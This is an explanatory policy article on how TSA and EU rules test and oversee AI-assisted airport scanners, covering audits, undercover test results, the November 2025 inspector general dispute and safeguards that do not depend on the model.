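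DHS disputed the report's overall conclusion, saying that the manufacturer had already loaded the algorithm onto the machines and that the department had approved its use based on a TSA evaluation. But the independent assessment was missing. The director assessed other candidate scanners in July 2021 but not this upgrade, and the inspector general left the recommendation unresolved.

The audit also describes an exception under which DHS had authorised TSA to change detection algorithms without going back to the department, but only on systems that had completed the approval process. These scanners had not completed it, so the exception did not apply to them.

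By June 2023 TSA had installed new body scanner software at about 340 airports, and officials expected it to find more threats and raise fewer false alarms. In data from 20 airports, 25% to 27% of passengers received a pat-down, compared with about 52% in the previous year's assessment, according to Sherman.

Halving the number of pat-downs benefits passengers, but it does not show that detection improved. Suppose the old software caught 95% of threats and flagged 52% of harmless passengers. If the new version were no better at telling threats from harmless passengers and only had a higher threshold, reducing false alarms to 26% would lower its hit rate to about 83%, assuming the bell curves have equal widths. If it were better, the hit rate could have stayed the same or risen. Outsiders can see the pat-downs but not the hit rate, so they cannot tell which happened.

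Even TSA may not have known how often its body scanners detected threats in daily use. Defense Daily's *TSA Not Monitoring Key Performance Requirements For Body Scanners, IG Says* reports that the inspector general found TSA was not monitoring the scanners' probability of detection or the number of passengers they processed.

An average false-alarm rate can hide differences between people too. Officers in all 12 of GAO's discussion groups had noticed frequent alarms on some passengers, including transgender people and people wearing religious headwear or with certain hairstyles. TSA planned to record the causes of additional searches, but GAO had not received the data by October 2023.

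Testing updates to image-based software need not be slow, because the software works on finished scans. A laboratory could keep a private library of scans, including some of disguised threats, and run every new version on them before release, checking the hit rate for each kind of item. This would catch a version that had become worse, but not a scanner whose images had deteriorated, so it would complement image-quality tests.

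### Does the law require tests with disguised threats?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers aviation security equipment only indirectly. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to equipment covered by the civil aviation security regulation, Regulation 300/2008, which the Act lists in Annex I, Section B. Instead, Article 102 amends that regulation to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules for approving and using security equipment that contains AI.

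One of those requirements, Article 15 on robustness and cybersecurity, calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, which would include adversarial concealment. The Act therefore gives the Commission a reason to require tests for such attacks on checkpoint software. It does not itself impose those tests on scanner manufacturers, because it only obliges the Commission to take the requirements into account. The detailed performance requirements are not public, so outsiders cannot see what the Commission has done.

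US tests are similarly hard to judge from outside because the standards are classified. They might include disguised threats. The government knows about the risk, since its laboratory has asked suppliers for ways to identify disguise techniques, but that request doesn't show that certification covers them.

### Undercover tests

In an undercover or "red team" test, investigators pose as passengers and try to take simulated weapons or explosives through a checkpoint. This tests the scanner, software, operator and search together under real conditions.

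The best-known American results date from June 2015, when ABC News reported leaked findings that the inspector general's testers had got through in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96%. With 70 attempts, the margin of error runs from about 88% to 99%, so chance cannot explain the high rate. Defense Daily reported that John Roth, then inspector general, told a House subcommittee the outcome "was not a surprise" to his office or to TSA, whose own tests had shown similar results.

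A second round of tests in 2017 found weaknesses in both the equipment and the officers' work, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*. ABC News reported from a source that the failure rate was about 80%. TSA accepted the findings and promised better procedures and new technology, according to Good Morning America. The official figures stayed secret. International Airport Review reported that a member of the House committee reminded colleagues that their briefing "must remain classified".

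These rates date from before CT scanners and the newer body-scanner software became common, so they are a poor guide to today's checkpoints. They also differ greatly from the 21% miss rate in covert tests at one European airport, but those tests used different testers, items and procedures, and nothing published allows a fair comparison.

A test is meaningful only if staff don't know it is happening. In an earlier case, according to Defense Daily, the inspector general found that TSA officials had compromised tests of airport access controls by passing on the testers' methods and a description of one tester.

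Even a well-run undercover test can hide the software's misses. Suppose testers try 20 disguised items, the software misses 10, and operators spot 6 of those 10. If officers stop every item that either the software or an operator flags, 4 get through. The report would show a failure rate of 20%, although the software missed half the items. To measure the software's own miss rate, testers would have to save each scan and record whether the software marked the threat.

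The testers would also need a disguise designed to mislead a learned model, and making one takes different skills from hiding something from a person. An ordinary red team could run hundreds of tests without such a disguise and never learn how the software would respond to one.

### The audit of November 2025

The latest dispute shows that a problem found in testing can go uncorrected. The public accounts concern a change DHS made to checkpoint procedure in July 2025, not a disguise meant to fool a machine-learning model.

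The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, considered one finding from that summer's undercover tests so urgent that he sent the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, a rare "Seven-Day Letter" on 26 August, according to Capitol Releases. On 18 September DHS restricted access to the finding to 13 people: three members of Congress, two employees of the inspector general, seven of DHS and one in the president's executive office. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that TSA's leaders were not among them, although TSA would have had to correct the problem.

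Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November 2025. DHS then had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do. It missed the deadline and did not answer letters sent in December, February and March. Noem had told lawmakers under oath that DHS had implemented all the recommendations. Cuffari wrote on 4 March 2026 that he had received no evidence of this, "written or oral", and the recommendations remained "open and unresolved".

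In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security* (2026), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Noem of disregarding the warning. In April Democratic Senator Tammy Duckworth asked TSA to reverse the change, CBS News reported. When DHS introduced the change, it said that new technology and several layers of security would keep standards as high as before.

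Noem had left office by then, but her successor, Markwayne Mullin, kept the policy. After a congressman called a classified briefing on it "very concerning", Mullin said at a House hearing on 18 November 2026 that the policy had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, Fox News).

Nobody outside the classified briefings can say which side is right about the risk, but the handling of the audit is easier to judge. Classification is meant to keep a weakness from attackers, and here it also kept the finding from the agency that had to deal with it. The same could happen if a future test exposed a weakness in a learned model. A rule that the agency operating the equipment always receives the findings, and has cleared staff to read them, would prevent this while keeping the findings secret.

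### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

Random searches work whether or not the software has marked a bag, so they deter an attacker who needs practice runs. If officers searched 5% of cleared bags at random, someone who sent a real prohibited item through ten times would have about a 40% chance of being searched at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if the software missed the item every time.

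Searches of cleared bags are less useful for measuring how much the software misses. Suppose American checkpoints missed as many firearms in a year as they found in 2024, about 6,700. Searching one cleared bag in every thousand would mean about 2.1 million searches a year, which would take roughly 50 full-time officers at three minutes per search. They would expect to find about seven of the missed guns, but chance could make the number anything from two to twelve. Deliberately disguised threats are presumably much rarer than forgotten guns, so such a programme might run for years without finding one.

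Controlling access to the machines protects against tampering with image files and software, which searches would not reveal. TSA requires its CT scanners to let only authenticated users perform their assigned functions, and to enforce this 95% of the time, according to DHS OIG. A scanner that met only that minimum would depend heavily on other protections, such as locked equipment rooms and logs of every software change.

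Two recent audits suggest that access control needs as much attention as detection. One found weaknesses in TSA's computer systems that could let an attacker compromise networks (Wilkinson, 2026, *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*). That finding concerns TSA's systems in general and does not establish that anyone could reach a scanner. The other found that TSA had not enforced its own vetting rules at about 20 airports. Some workers got badges before their background checks were complete, and some kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). Better image software would not make up for poor vetting, because a badge holder may be able to reach places that a passenger cannot.

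Other safeguards limit the harm if a threat gets through. Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, quotes security technologist Bruce Schneier, who argues that the most important improvements since the attacks of 11 September 2001 were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back. A locked cockpit door protects the pilots from a hijacker even if the scanner missed a weapon, but it does not protect against a bomb, so detecting explosives at the checkpoint still matters a great deal.
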